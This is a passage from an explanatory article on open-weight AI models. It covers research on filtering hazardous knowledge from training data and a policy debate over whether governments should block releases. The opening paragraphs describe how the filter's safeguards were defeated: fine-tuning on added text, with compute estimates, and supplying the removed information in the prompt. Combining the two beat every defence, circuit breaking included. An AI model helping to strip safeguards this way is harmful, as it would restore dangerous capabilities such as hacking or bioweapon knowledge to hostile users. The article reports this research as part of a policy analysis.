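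The attack was still small. It used 300 million tokens of text, about 0.05% as many as the 550 billion the models had originally learned from. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so a model with 6.9 billion weights would need about 1.2 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations. A modern data-centre processor doing 400 trillion operations a second would finish in about nine hours. A determined group could run a far longer attack, but it would also need enough suitable text and people who could tell whether the model had learned it correctly.

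An easier way around the filter was to supply the missing information along with the question. Circuit breaking, a further kind of training, helped against this attack by scrambling the model's internal processing of harmful material. But none of the defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied information.

O'Brien and colleagues did not build their models to compete with the best ones, so their experiment does not show how much a leading developer would lose by filtering. Hacking may be harder to remove than biology, because writing a secure program takes much of the same knowledge as attacking an insecure one. A filtered successor could also make the old, unfiltered copies more valuable to people who want the knowledge that was removed.

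### Should governments block some releases?

Laws and replacement models do little about copies held by hostile users, so the decision to publish matters more than anything a government does later. Supporters and opponents of open models often agree on this. Buytaert, who firmly supports open weights, calls irreversibility the strongest argument for restricting a release.

MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, wants the government to review open and closed models alike and ban those that fail. He opposes a general ban on open models. He responds to the objection that users can strip the safeguards from open models by arguing that people can also remove them from closed models, through fine-tuning or distillation. This is true, but a closed model's developer may notice the attempt and can close the user's account.

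The journalist Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, thinks a ban would only stop legitimate American companies and researchers, because people elsewhere would have the weights within minutes. MacCarthy answers that gun laws work even though criminals break them, and that a US ban could reach Hugging Face and the large cloud companies. The comparison with guns is weak because somebody has to manufacture and transport every gun, whereas one surviving copy of a model can supply the whole world. Copyright is a closer comparison, and it supports a more modest claim for a ban. Laws against piracy have made it less convenient and kept most businesses away from it, but anyone who wants a pirated film can find one.

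A ban before publication avoids this problem because no copies have been distributed. Buytaert would allow one only if the government had clear evidence that the release would make catastrophic harm, such as mass deaths, much easier than it is with closed models and other available tools. The government would also need clear evidence that blocking the release would meaningfully reduce the danger, not just send people to another country's model. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that any open model met the first condition, though he expected that one eventually would. He also worries that rules only the largest companies can satisfy would protect them from competition without making anyone safer. More than 230 companies and organisations have signed a letter defending open weights.

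The dispute is partly about who should bear the burden of proof. Özcan and colleagues warn that people may discover a model has crossed a dangerous threshold only after it has been released and misused. A government that waits for clear evidence could therefore act too late, but acting on suspicion would block many harmless models. They propose stricter conditions for more capable models and perhaps limiting some weights to verified users, an approach they develop further in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* They point out that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting tests comparable to OpenAI's. Shared standards would at least prevent the least careful developer from deciding for everyone what is safe to release.

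Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, takes a similar position. According to Buytaert, Amodei denies wanting to ban open weights, calls models without dangerous abilities a public good, and supports mandatory testing of sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Anthropic competes with open models, so it would gain from restrictions on them. Many opponents of restrictions also have a commercial interest, including the chip maker Nvidia, which MacCarthy names as a leader of the campaign for open models.

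The strongest practical objection is that one government can achieve little alone. By Raschka's December figures, the best American open model was about twelve weeks behind the best Chinese one. If Washington had blocked every American open release, the world's most capable open model would still have been available. A Chinese block would have left the rest of the world with the American model, a delay of about twelve weeks. That is long enough to install many security updates but too short to put DNA screening in place.

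A longer delay would require the two governments to act together. MacCarthy argues that they could do so on narrow, technical dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and notes that they already cooperate against child abuse networks and online scam centres. He thinks the United States would have more influence in such talks if it made access to its market depend on passing a safety review. China's draft shows that its government also considers some AI hacking tools too dangerous to export, though so far it has chosen to let open releases through almost automatically.
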